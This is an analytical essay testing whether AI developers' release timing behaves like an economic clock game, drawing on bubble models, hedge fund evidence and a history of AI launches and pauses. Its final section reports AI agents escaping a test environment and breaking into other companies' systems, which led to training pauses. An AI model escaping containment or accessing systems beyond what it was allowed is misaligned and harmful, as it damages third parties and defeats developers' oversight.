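Suppose two traders hold an asset whose price grows 2 percent a day faster than money kept elsewhere. A crash always halves the price, and the bubble bursts on day 200 if neither has sold. Each trader believes there is a 1 percent chance that the other is a committed rider. If both planned to sell on day 0, one would get the full price and the other half of it, or 75 percent on average. A trader who planned to hold on instead would have a 99 percent chance of getting half and a 1 percent chance of reaching day 200 and selling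 at 55 times the starting price, after allowing for what money earns elsewhere. Her average would be 104 percent of the starting price, so she holds on.

In Matsushima's equilibrium, nobody sells for a time. Each trader then picks a selling date at random, in such a way that the other faces a constant hazard rate. The sell-out condition gives the rate, as it did for the crowd: growth of 2 percent divided by a loss of one half, or 4 percent a day. The first date on which a crash can happen is

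T − (I − 1) × L × ln(1/ε)/(g − r),

where T is the last date, L is the share of the price lost in a crash and ε is the chance that a given rival is a committed rider. For the two traders this is day 85, and the crash usually follows within two weeks. If it doesn't, each trader becomes more convinced that the other is a committed rider, and by day 150 she puts the chance at 14 percent.

The model's weak point is its treatment of the crash. Matsushima assumes that a trader who doesn't sell before the crash still gets a fixed share of the bubble price, however far that price has risen above the true value. In a clock game, that trader gets only the true value. Matsushima notes that rational traders gain mainly because the post-crash price keeps rising, and hardly at all by exploiting traders committed to riding the bubble.

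The two explanations for delay predict different responses to the same change. The table compares Matsushima's two traders with the large crowd that had a 90-day awareness window, with days counted from the turning point.

| Change | Crowd with staggered signals | Two traders who fear nothing but a rational rival |
|---|---|---|
| The last date moves from day 200 to day 300 | The price still falls on day 64.5 | The first possible crash moves from day 85 to day 185 |
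| A public announcement reveals the turning point | The price falls at once | No change, because both already knew |
| Everyone becomes certain that no rival is a committed rider | No change | The price falls at once |

The order of sales would also help to distinguish the model with staggered signals, in which traders who heard earlier sell earlier, from Matsushima's model, in which the order is random.

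The Waseda experiment was probably too short to test Matsushima's explanation. Experienced students with a public signal waited only briefly, which seems to count against the explanation, but those rounds ended at most 20 periods after the turning point. With five players, 5 percent growth, a crash that halves the price and a 1 percent chance of a committed rider, his formula requires a last date at least 184 periods away. The formula is only a rough guide here because the students' game ended at the third sale instead of the first.

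### Traders who arrive as the price rises

In the original model, all the traders hold the stock from the beginning. Tangpi and Wang (2024), in *Optimal bubble riding with price-dependent entry*, let traders arrive during the boom. Each trader buys in when the price first crosses their personal threshold. New arrivals make the price grow faster, which brings in more traders. In one version, if the price would grow 2 percent a day with everyone in the market, it grows 1 percent a day when half have arrived. The bubble bursts when the average holding of those in the market falls too low, or at a random time for outside reasons.

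In an earlier model by Tangpi and Wang, entry dates did not depend on the price. In their simulations of it, traders tried to delay the burst if the bubble was large enough.

This only partly answers the objection that prices should respond to trading, because arrivals push the price up during the bubble but sales don't push it down until after the burst. The newer model also removes much of the uncertainty that defines a clock game. Everyone can see the price, so in a large crowd everyone can work out how many traders have arrived and is less unsure of her place in the queue than Ruth was. Tangpi and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists but give no formula for the wait, so we can't tell from their results whether more realistic entry would make it longer or shorter.

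### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

In all these models, informed investors can hold shares they know to be overpriced. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked whether real investors did so. They studied hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions and are among the most sophisticated investors. The larger ones must report their US shareholdings to the regulator every quarter, and Brunnermeier and Nagel collected the reports of 53 managers from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

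When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31 percent of their shareholdings in technology stocks, compared with 21 percent for the market as a whole. They had raised the figure from 16 to 29 percent in a single quarter of 1999, just before technology prices nearly doubled. The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so the funds might still have been betting against the bubble. To check, Brunnermeier and Nagel compared the funds' returns with those of technology stocks and found no sign that short positions cancelled out the holdings.

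The funds did not leave the technology sector before it crashed, but they timed individual stocks better. One quarter before a typical technology stock peaked, they owned 0.54 percent of its shares, and by the end of the peak quarter they owned 0.40 percent. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5 percent a quarter. With only 12 quarters of data, this could partly be luck, but the funds showed no such skill with other kinds of stock. This pattern makes it less likely that they failed to notice the bubble.

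Fund managers risked losing clients whether they sold technology stocks or bought them. Tiger Management sold almost all its technology stocks in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of that year, and Tiger announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology prices began to fall. Soros Fund Management bet on a crash in 1999, but too early. In the third quarter it raised the share of technology stocks in its portfolio from under 20 percent to about 60 percent, and new money came in. It lost clients after the crash but survived.

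In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, Soros would have returned to the market only after a joint sale had failed, but Brunnermeier and Nagel do not identify a public event from which traders would have learned of such a failure.

Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu (2011) studied a wider range of investors. They found that institutions bought heavily during the boom, and that in March 2000 many of them sold while individuals bought faster than before. They see this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier, whose model predicts that informed traders will sell to less careful buyers. However, the many institutions that sold that month could also have been reacting to the same news.

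### Hoare's Bank and the South Sea bubble

Fund managers may ride a bubble because they fear losing clients, as Tiger did. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) studies Hoare's Bank, a young London bank with no such conflict between managers and clients. South Sea Company shares cost a little over £100 in January 1720, rose to several times that price by the summer and were back near £125 in December. Using records of daily trades, Temin and Voth argue that the bank knew the shares were overpriced and bought them anyway. It could have bet against them instead. The bank made over £28,000 when £200 a year was a comfortable income, according to the excerpt in *How to Ride Market Manias* (2014).

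One profitable bank cannot show how often this strategy worked. Thomas Guy, another successful investor, sold his South Sea shares at an average of £420, about half the later peak, according to Financial History (2018). He made a large profit because he paid less than a quarter of his selling price. He also sold options that would have paid off if the price had fallen in time, but they expired about a month too early, and his loss on them is an example of synchronization risk.

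### Why the investors waited

The trading records show that some informed investors rode bubbles and profited, but not that staggered awareness was the reason. Temin and Voth attribute the bank's success to predictable enthusiasm among other investors, and suggest that informed investors may attack a bubble only when some event leads them to act together. Brunnermeier and Nagel mention a rival theory, in which informed investors buy after good news because they expect trend-followers to pay more later. Under both accounts, informed investors could ride a bubble and profit even if each knew how early she had learned of it relative to the others.

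The important news in 1999 may not have been private, either. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate that internet share prices at the peak made sense only if the average firm would outgrow some of the fastest-growing firms in history and shareholders would accept no return for decades. Informed investors could have made a similar calculation from published figures. They may still have disagreed about how long the boom would last. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model allows for such disagreement, but holdings data do not record it.

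Quarterly reports cannot show how long a fund waited to sell after recognising the bubble. A fund that recognised it in January 1999 and waited 14 months would report the same sale as one that recognised it in March 2000 and sold immediately. To tell them apart, researchers would need dated evidence of when each fund recognised the bubble, such as internal memos or letters to clients. They could then check whether the funds that recognised the bubble first were also the first to sell, and whether funds waited longer when opinions were more spread out.

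## Deciding whether AI releases form a clock game

Almost all the evidence on clock games comes from markets, but Brunnermeier and Morgan had wider uses in mind. In their slides, they list four features that launching a high-tech product shares with other timing decisions: the time has to be ripe, there is room for only K players, whoever moves first takes more risk, and nobody is sure when rivals will move. An AI developer with an unreleased system seems to be in much the same position.

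No published work appears to apply a clock game to AI releases. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) comes closest, but in its model two firms start work at the same time and quality improves on a schedule both know. Whoever releases first gets the larger share of the market. Suppose that share is 60 percent, firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and quality gets 63 percent of the way to its ceiling in the first year. A firm with no rival would then release after 2.4 years, while the first of two rivals would release after about 0.7 years.

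Qi concludes that both firms release on the early date. But by Qi's own condition, leading on that date gives the same payoff as following at 2.4 years, and a tie gives less than either, so one of the firms should hold back. More importantly for the comparison with clock games, neither firm has private news, so neither has to wonder whether it heard early or late. Qi cites Abreu and Brunnermeier only for a loose parallel, that rules about timing can make people act sooner.

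Other papers on AI use their work for its original purpose. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites it when examining whether AI is in a financial bubble. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) scores the reasoning of AI trading agents on whether they delay because they are unsure when others will sell. Neither paper is about AI releases, so the comparison has to start from the elements of a clock game.

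### Is readiness one shared fact?

A clock game needs a turning point that is the same for every player. For AI developers, it might be the date when customers become willing to rely on a new kind of product, such as an agent that handles their payments. Each developer would learn this from its own trials and sales talks, some sooner than others. The turning point might instead be the date when enough computing power and published research have accumulated for any well-funded laboratory to build a particular capability.

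The argument for a shared date is that developers use similar methods, so what works for one will probably work for the others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this similarity with two firms, each of which can release now or test for one period and release later. Suppose each firm's system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and testing catches 60 percent of unsafe systems. A system that passes still has a 15 percent chance of being unsafe. If the correlation between the two systems is one half, seeing the rival release safely lowers that chance to 7 percent, and seeing the rival's system cause harm raises it to 43 percent.

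The firm would learn nothing about its own system's safety from the rival's release if the correlation were zero, and would know for certain whether its system was safe if the correlation were one. The correlation therefore measures how far readiness is shared, at least where safety is concerned. The model still has no turning point, because each system is either safe or unsafe from the start and nothing changes on an unknown date.

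The argument against a shared date is that a system becomes ready only when its own developer has trained it, fixed its faults and found the chips to run it. Developers reach that stage at different times mainly because they do the work at different times, not because some hear news later than others. A trader who has not heard that a share is overpriced can still sell it at any time, but a developer cannot release a system it has not built.

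If readiness is individual in this way, the patent race of Hopenhayn and Squintani fits better than a clock game. Two firms each work on an innovation whose value rises in random jumps that the other firm cannot see. Either can end the race at any moment by patenting what it has, which leaves the rival worse off. A firm knows only that its rival has not patented yet. Each firm patents once its innovation is good enough, and it lowers that standard as time passes because the rival has probably been making progress too. Late in the race, a firm has to assume that the rival will patent after its next jump. Suppose a jump adds $1 million on average, both firms' jumps are equally frequent, and the loser gets nothing. Leaving aside costs and impatience, a firm should then patent as soon as its innovation is worth $1 million. If it waits, the next jump is equally likely to be its own, which would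 add $1 million on average, or the rival's, which would lose it the $1 million it has. Early in the race, when the rival had barely started, the firm would have held out for much more.

In a clock game, players wait equally long after their signals no matter when the signals come, except early in the game. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, however, a firm lowers its standard for patenting when no rival has patented for a long time, so it may patent something in the third year that it would have kept working on in the first.

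A developer also learns more about its rivals from a signal that the moment has come than from finishing its own training run. If the window of awareness is 90 days, a developer that gets the signal knows that all its rivals will have theirs within 90 days. A developer that finishes its training run learns much less about when the others will finish theirs, and nothing if their progress is independent. A rival's release might persuade a developer that was unsure about the market to release too, but it can't help one whose system does not work yet.

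Some economists have studied private clocks without a common turning point. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private and choose how long to let their ideas mature, while a rival may publish first and get the credit. If the breakthrough is a finished training run, this describes a good part of what an AI developer does. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models two players who enter at random secret times, and each finds out that the other exists only when the other moves and ends the game. In this model, the pressure to move does not simply rise or fall over time, and secrecy lets the players keep more of the gains that competition would otherwise use up.

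These models of individual progress seem the better choice for the question of whether a capability exists at all. The clock game is more plausible for the subset of AI releases in which several developers already have a working product and are trying to find out whether customers, or perhaps regulators, will accept it.

### Who has private news, and about what

Developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. For the study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal systems, along with non-public information about what those systems could do and how fast progress was going.

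But competitors in a patent race also have private knowledge of their own systems. A clock game requires private news about something that affects everyone. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public, but that information is also about what each competitor can do.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes closer to giving players news about a common fact, since each of its two laboratories receives its own private warnings of danger from AI. But the laboratories decide whether to start a costly safety project and share the evidence, rather than when to release.

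News about the market may not stay private for long either. Customers talk to several suppliers, employees change jobs, and a product that sells well soon gets noticed. If news spreads within a few days, the window of awareness is short and the clock game predicts hardly any waiting.

The players in a clock game also know the length of the window within which they will all learn that the moment has come. No AI developer could be sure that all its rivals will learn of an event within, say, 90 days. A developer might have a rough estimate, and the reasoning would probably still hold with one, but nobody has worked out how rough the estimate can be.

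In one version of their AI race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the simpler assumption that internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until deployment. A fixed delay does not produce the uncertainty of a clock game. If every developer released exactly six months after a breakthrough, each release would reveal the date of the breakthrough. As with Halpern and Moses's machines, that uncertainty arises only when the length of the delay is unknown.

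### Late news and wrong news

In a clock game, a player may learn late that the turning point has passed, but she never receives a false signal that it has. AI developers can wrongly conclude that it has passed. A pilot with enthusiastic customers may reveal little about ordinary ones, and a system that passes its safety tests may still be unsafe, as in the example with the 15 percent chance.

The best-known model of this second problem is the *unilateralist's curse*. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and could each take some step alone. In one example, a team of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Each person estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate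 is positive.

Suppose six AI developers are in this position, the true value of a release is −1, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that the release would do good. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65 percent. The most optimistic developer decides for all six, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

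The other players therefore have more reason to trust the first mover in a clock game than under the unilateralist's curse. In a clock game, she moves first because she learned early that the turning point had passed, and anyone who sees her move can correctly infer that it has. Under the unilateralist's curse, the first mover has the highest estimate in the group, which is probably too high, so the others have good reason not to follow.

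Careful players can allow for this by asking how good acting would look if everyone else had decided against it, and acting only if it still looks good. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each member of a pair should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only on one above 1. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone, when it depends on how those members reason. That seems right, and Bostrom and colleagues also say that sufficiently rational people can manage the curse without communicating.

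Competitors who care only about themselves have a similar reason to hesitate. In *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021), two players get independent signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. A player who finds she can still be first has to consider that her rival may have held back because of bad news. The more private the signals are, the later the players invest.

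A developer may wait a long time before a release because it expects its rivals to be slow to learn that the moment has come, or because it doubts what it has heard. A long wait alone therefore doesn't show that the releases form a clock game. Real developers probably wait for both reasons. If they can see one another's releases, they may also copy one another's mistakes, as the traders did when one of them sold by accident.

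### What a developer gains by waiting

Waiting lets a developer improve its system, test it and make it cheaper to run. In Qi's model, quality always rises with development time, though more and more slowly. Waiting can also reduce harm to others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release window of 48 rounds for an AI system that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Releasing the system to defenders first gives them time to fix the flaws.

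Developers may also gain by letting someone else go first. In Choi and colleagues' model, a rival's safe release gives a developer evidence about its own system without having to release it. With the numbers used earlier, this evidence cuts the remaining risk by more than half. When testing is poor and the systems are very similar, firms in the model may hold back because each hopes to learn from the other's release, even though their combined earnings would be higher if both released early. Players in the basic clock game don't have this motive, since they wait because the payoff grows, and a rival's move only uses up a place.

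The case against treating AI releases as a clock game is that finished systems become outdated. In a clock game, the payoff from moving keeps growing at the same rate until the game ends, but an AI system held back for a year has to compete with whatever came out in the meantime, including its own developer's newer work. The gain from waiting is probably high at first, while there are serious faults to fix, and later turns into a loss. A developer may still gain by waiting for a while, but the growth rate g is at best an average over a short period.

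### How many developers can release in time?

In the market, the critical number K is the number of sales that brings the price down. For AI, it would have to be the number of releases after which another release no longer earns an early advantage. Such a limit might exist if large customers try only three suppliers before choosing one. Choi and colleagues also point out that the cost of building leading systems is rising so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer firms.

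There is no obvious sudden change at the third AI release, or at any other. The advantage of being early more likely shrinks a little with each release, because customers who have already signed up with one supplier are lost to the second firm to release as well as to the fourth. In a clock game, the last player to get out in time does best, whereas in Choi and colleagues' model and in Qi's, the first firm to release gets the largest market share. Most people who worry about an AI race also have this advantage for the first firm in mind.

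An example shows how much depends on K. **Its numbers are invented**, and nobody has measured any of them for AI. Six developers each have a finished product that customers do not want yet. Each day there is a 1 percent chance (λ) that customers become ready. Each developer learns of this at a random time in the following 90 days (η). Holding the product back to improve it raises what a release would earn by 2 percent a day (g). A developer that releases too late earns only what it would have earned on the day customers became ready.

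If three developers can release in time, this is the six traders' game again, and each developer waits 22.9 days.

If only one can, the Kummer function has to describe the earliest of the five rivals' signals, where before it described the third:

Φ(1, 6, 0.9) = 1 + 0.15 + 0.0193 + 0.0022 + … = 1.1717

Φ(1, 6, −0.9) = 1 − 0.15 + 0.0193 − 0.0022 + … = 0.8673.

The waiting-time formula from Brunnermeier and Morgan then gives

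τ = 50 ln[(0.01 × 0.8673)/(0.02 − 0.01 × 1.1717)] = 50 ln(1.047) = 2.3 days.

| | Three can release in time | Only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per day of being too late, at the planned release | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Average loss a developer will risk | 74% | 29% |
| Wait after the signal | 22.9 days | 2.3 days |
| First release, days after the turning point (average) | 35.8 | 15.2 |

Reducing the number of places from three to one cuts the wait to a tenth, because any one of a developer's five rivals can now take the only place first. Anyone who thinks of AI as a winner-takes-all race should therefore expect developers to wait very little, even if their signals are as spread out as they are here.

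The 22.9-day wait depends on the unrealistic assumption that developers cannot see one another's releases. If they can, the first developer waits 18.5 days and the others release immediately afterwards. With only one place, visibility makes no difference because the first release ends the game.

Small changes to the other numbers also affect the wait. If improvements add 1.5 percent a day, the wait with three places drops from 23 days to about 9. If news and progress move by the week instead of the day, the 23 days become 23 weeks, or more than five months. When students at Berkeley played the hidden-move game with the example's original numbers and three places, those who sold in time waited only 7 to 12 periods.

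### What a late developer loses

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why being early might be an advantage. Early users supply data that improve the system, customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent knows their habits, and a laboratory with better systems can use them to build the next ones faster. The last reason favors building early more than releasing early, because it doesn't require a public release. Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that the data advantage may be weak when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stop helping.

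Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case of the loss, a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can) in which the second to deploy gets roughly nothing. Tan argues that because a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect a player's comparison between going first and going second. This argument depends on that equality. A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, or that another year of work would make it safer, has a reason to consider the size of the catastrophe when it chooses a date.

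How the loss from acting late grows matters as much as its size. In a clock game, a late player gets a payoff that stopped growing at the turning point, so each further day of waiting puts more at risk. Eventually the risk is no longer worth taking, and this determines how long players wait.

A late AI developer can keep improving its product and may lose only part of its share of the market. Suppose being late always costs half of what a timely release would earn. In the example with three places, the chance of being too late is 2.7 percent a day, so waiting another day costs 1.35 percent on average and earns 2 percent. That comparison stays the same however long everybody waits, so the developers wait until their improvements slow down. With one place, another day costs 3.4 percent, so they release as soon as they get their signals. Under this assumption, the fear of rivals determines whether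 developers wait, but not how long. This is a serious problem for applying the formula to AI, and it would remain even if all the numbers were known.

### Can a developer take a release back?

In Brunnermeier and Morgan's game, a player who moves leaves the game permanently. Some AI releases are nearly as irreversible. Once a developer has let people download a system, it can't get the copies back. If it offers the system only over the internet, it can withdraw it later, but rivals will already have learned that such a system can be built and that people want it.

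Still, developers can usually withdraw a product, and Choi and colleagues assume that a firm whose system turns out to be unsafe withdraws it before it causes further harm. The option to withdraw makes an early release less risky. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the unilateralist's curse is also milder, though still present, when someone can undo the action.

A release can also be partial. A developer can announce a system, show it to a few customers, give defenders early access as in *The Oracle's Gambit*, or open it to everyone with some abilities switched off. A trader with one share can only sell it or hold it. If a developer can secure most of the early advantage with a limited preview, it has less reason to choose between waiting and releasing, and outsiders will have trouble saying when it acted. The developer will also release another system before long, whereas a clock game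 ends for good.

### How well each ingredient fits

| Ingredient | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common turning point | Partly matches | Customers may become ready on one date for everybody, but each developer finishes its own system on its own date |
| Staggered private signals | Partly matches | Developers have private news, but mostly about their own systems, and nobody knows the length of the window |
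| Gain from waiting | Matches | More work and testing raise what a release earns, at least until the system starts to age |
| Loss from being late | Partly matches | Early release can bring lasting advantages, but a late developer can keep improving its product, so the loss need not grow as it does in a clock game |
| Critical number of moves | Fails | The early advantage probably shrinks with each release and does not vanish at a particular one, and the first to release often gains most |
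| Moves that cannot be undone | Partly matches | Developers cannot take back downloads or what rivals have learned, but they can withdraw a product, release it in stages and try again |

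## Checking developers' release record for waiting and cascades

If AI releases worked like a clock game with visible moves, developers would hold back finished systems until one of them released, and the others would then follow sooner than they had planned. We can't distinguish such a cascade from releases with a common cause by launch dates alone, so we also rely on company statements and journalists' sources to learn when the followers decided to release.

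### Chatbots in 2022

By autumn 2022, at least three developers could have launched a capable chatbot. Google had presented one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a release and left after managers refused. According to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

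Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

OpenAI had planned to wait for its next model, GPT-4. But Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that in mid-November its executives told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks, partly because some of them feared that a rival would release one first. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in the *Atlantic* that OpenAI had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

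This is the clearest case of preemption in the record. OpenAI was reacting to moves it could not see, as players do in the hidden-move game. Anthropic held Claude back to avoid speeding up the race, but if the *Atlantic* is right, rumours about Claude helped to speed it up.

Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. No rush of releases followed. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and every other developer learned from this that the public was ready.

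The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Google had held LaMDA back for 18 months before ChatGPT's launch, but it announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, less than four months after the launch. The hurry was expensive, since an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google already had the technology and a known reason for holding it back, and it changed its priorities because of a rival's launch, so this was a cascade.

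Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023. It said in *Core Views* that it could do so because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. By its own account, then, Anthropic also moved because others had. But it had waited so as not to push its rivals forward, whereas a player in a clock game waits for its own payoff to grow. Once ChatGPT was out, releasing Claude would do less harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), still describes a tension between leading the field, which makes it easier to raise safety standards, and speeding the field up.

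Microsoft had been testing a chatbot for its search engine Bing with users in India before ChatGPT appeared, although its release, also in February 2023, makes it look like another follower. As OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft also had early access to GPT-4. ChatGPT's success may have affected the launch date, but it can't explain the decision to build the product.

### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's code red

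On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It nearly matched OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition on X and added, "we will pull up some releases."

That is an unusually direct statement that a rival's move had changed a developer's timing. Yet OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, as OpenAI had announced in December. Three days after R1's release, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too, so OpenAI may have changed the terms of the release more than its date, a kind of response that a list of launch dates would not show.

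Alibaba released its model Qwen 2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. Reuters read the odd timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek, which is plausible but only an inference. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had time to react to the other's release, so a common cause is much more likely. OpenAI had shown four months earlier that training models to reason step by step worked well, and both companies had a reason to publish before the holiday.

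OpenAI had its own "code red" that December. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November to very good reviews, and on 1 December Altman told staff in a memo to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. *The Verge* reported that the company had moved the release up from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week.

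Either way, OpenAI could have moved the launch by only a few weeks, because the model must have been nearly finished when Gemini 3 appeared. OpenAI also used the memo to delay some products and hurry others, so a rival's release doesn't speed up everything a developer does.

### Launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called them "dueling models".

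No company can train and test a model in a few minutes, so neither company built its model in response to the other's launch. One of them may still have chosen the day or hour because it had heard about the other's plans. But OpenAI had its own reason to launch that week, as it was about to advertise its Codex app during the Super Bowl three days later.

Same-day launches are also less surprising than they look. In 2025 Anthropic released new Claude models on six dates and OpenAI released its main language models on 11, with one date in common, 5 August. If each company had picked its dates at random from about 250 working days, the chance of at least one match would have been about one in four. Including Google or any other company that launches often would make a match even more likely.

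To look for followers, we can count the days from each of Anthropic's releases to OpenAI's next one.

| Anthropic's release in 2025 | OpenAI's next language model | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | GPT-4.5 | 3 |
| Claude 4, 22 May | o3-pro | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August | gpt-oss | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | GPT-5.1 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 October | GPT-5.1 | 28 |
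| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | GPT-5.2 | 17 |

OpenAI followed two of the six releases with a launch of its own within a week. About 20 percent of days in the year were OpenAI launch dates or fell in the week before one, so we would expect 1.2 such cases by chance, and two could easily be luck. Six releases are too few to rule out copying, and counting minor models or other products would change the figures somewhat.

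The table also shows a weakness of searching for launches within a week of each other. GPT-5.2 is the release OpenAI is most likely to have hurried because of a rival, but it came 23 days after Gemini 3, so the search would miss it. The search would also pick up the pair of launches on 5 August, which probably had nothing to do with copying.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models with their publication dates, which would allow a larger count. But publication dates do not show when a developer finished a model or settled on a launch date. The next best evidence would be launch dates that companies announced or promised to customers in advance, because researchers could see whether a rival's release changed them.

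Some bunching of releases has ordinary causes. Several developers buy the same generation of Nvidia chips at about the same time, so the models they train on them tend to be ready together. Funding can also bunch releases, since companies seeking investors in the same months all want a new release to show them.

Releases near conferences are harder to classify. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had announced the date months earlier, so OpenAI could choose its own without seeing what Google would release. It may have chosen the day to get ahead of Google in the news, which would be preemption rather than a cascade. Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders would similarly sell just before a date that everyone can foresee.

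### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

In this case, Anthropic held back a finished capability but did so publicly, whereas a waiting player in a clock game reveals nothing. Anthropic told all its rivals that such a model could be built, but didn't offer it to most of the customers they were competing for. If the rivals had been holding back similar models, the announcement would have given them a good reason to release them quickly.

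OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) notes that this was one week after Anthropic launched another new model. As with GPT-5.2, OpenAI could have changed the launch date in that time but could hardly have developed the model. In the 2025 count, about one date in five fell within a week of an OpenAI launch, regardless of what Anthropic did, so the short gap is weak evidence that OpenAI changed anything.

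When OpenAI's own tests turned up similar abilities in August, it paused some work on its Astra model and delayed the wider release because Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). By 8 September, Fortune (2026) was describing GPT-6 Astra as newly released, so the delay lasted about a month at most.

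Both companies therefore held back a model with dangerous hacking skills, at least temporarily, about four months apart. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's example, but it said it acted on evidence about its own model. Neither company said it was delaying to get a better price or a bigger market share later.

### When developers pause

A pause, like a release, could spread from one developer to another. Players in the small-group game wait longer when they have fewer rivals, so a developer that sees a rival drop back, even temporarily, can take longer itself.

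The announcements in the summer of 2026 look like such a chain. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the details on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

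But Anthropic had its own reasons to pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its pause followed two incidents in late July and lasted several weeks. The pause therefore probably began before OpenAI's statement of 18 August, although Anthropic could already have known about OpenAI's pause from Altman's remarks in July.

Nolan also describes pressures that acted on both companies. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and some people in the industry credited the letter with both pauses. The letter can't explain OpenAI's first steps, because it was a reaction to the incidents, and OpenAI had restricted its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face incident. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell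 shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look careful. Similar accidents, the letter and the planned share sales could account for the two pauses without either company copying the other.

The letter's signatories said that competition prevented any single developer from slowing down alone. The summer's pauses show that the leading developers can at least stop some of their training for a few weeks despite that competition. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped from its test environment, and later said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

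On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This time there had been no incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) before training the model. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

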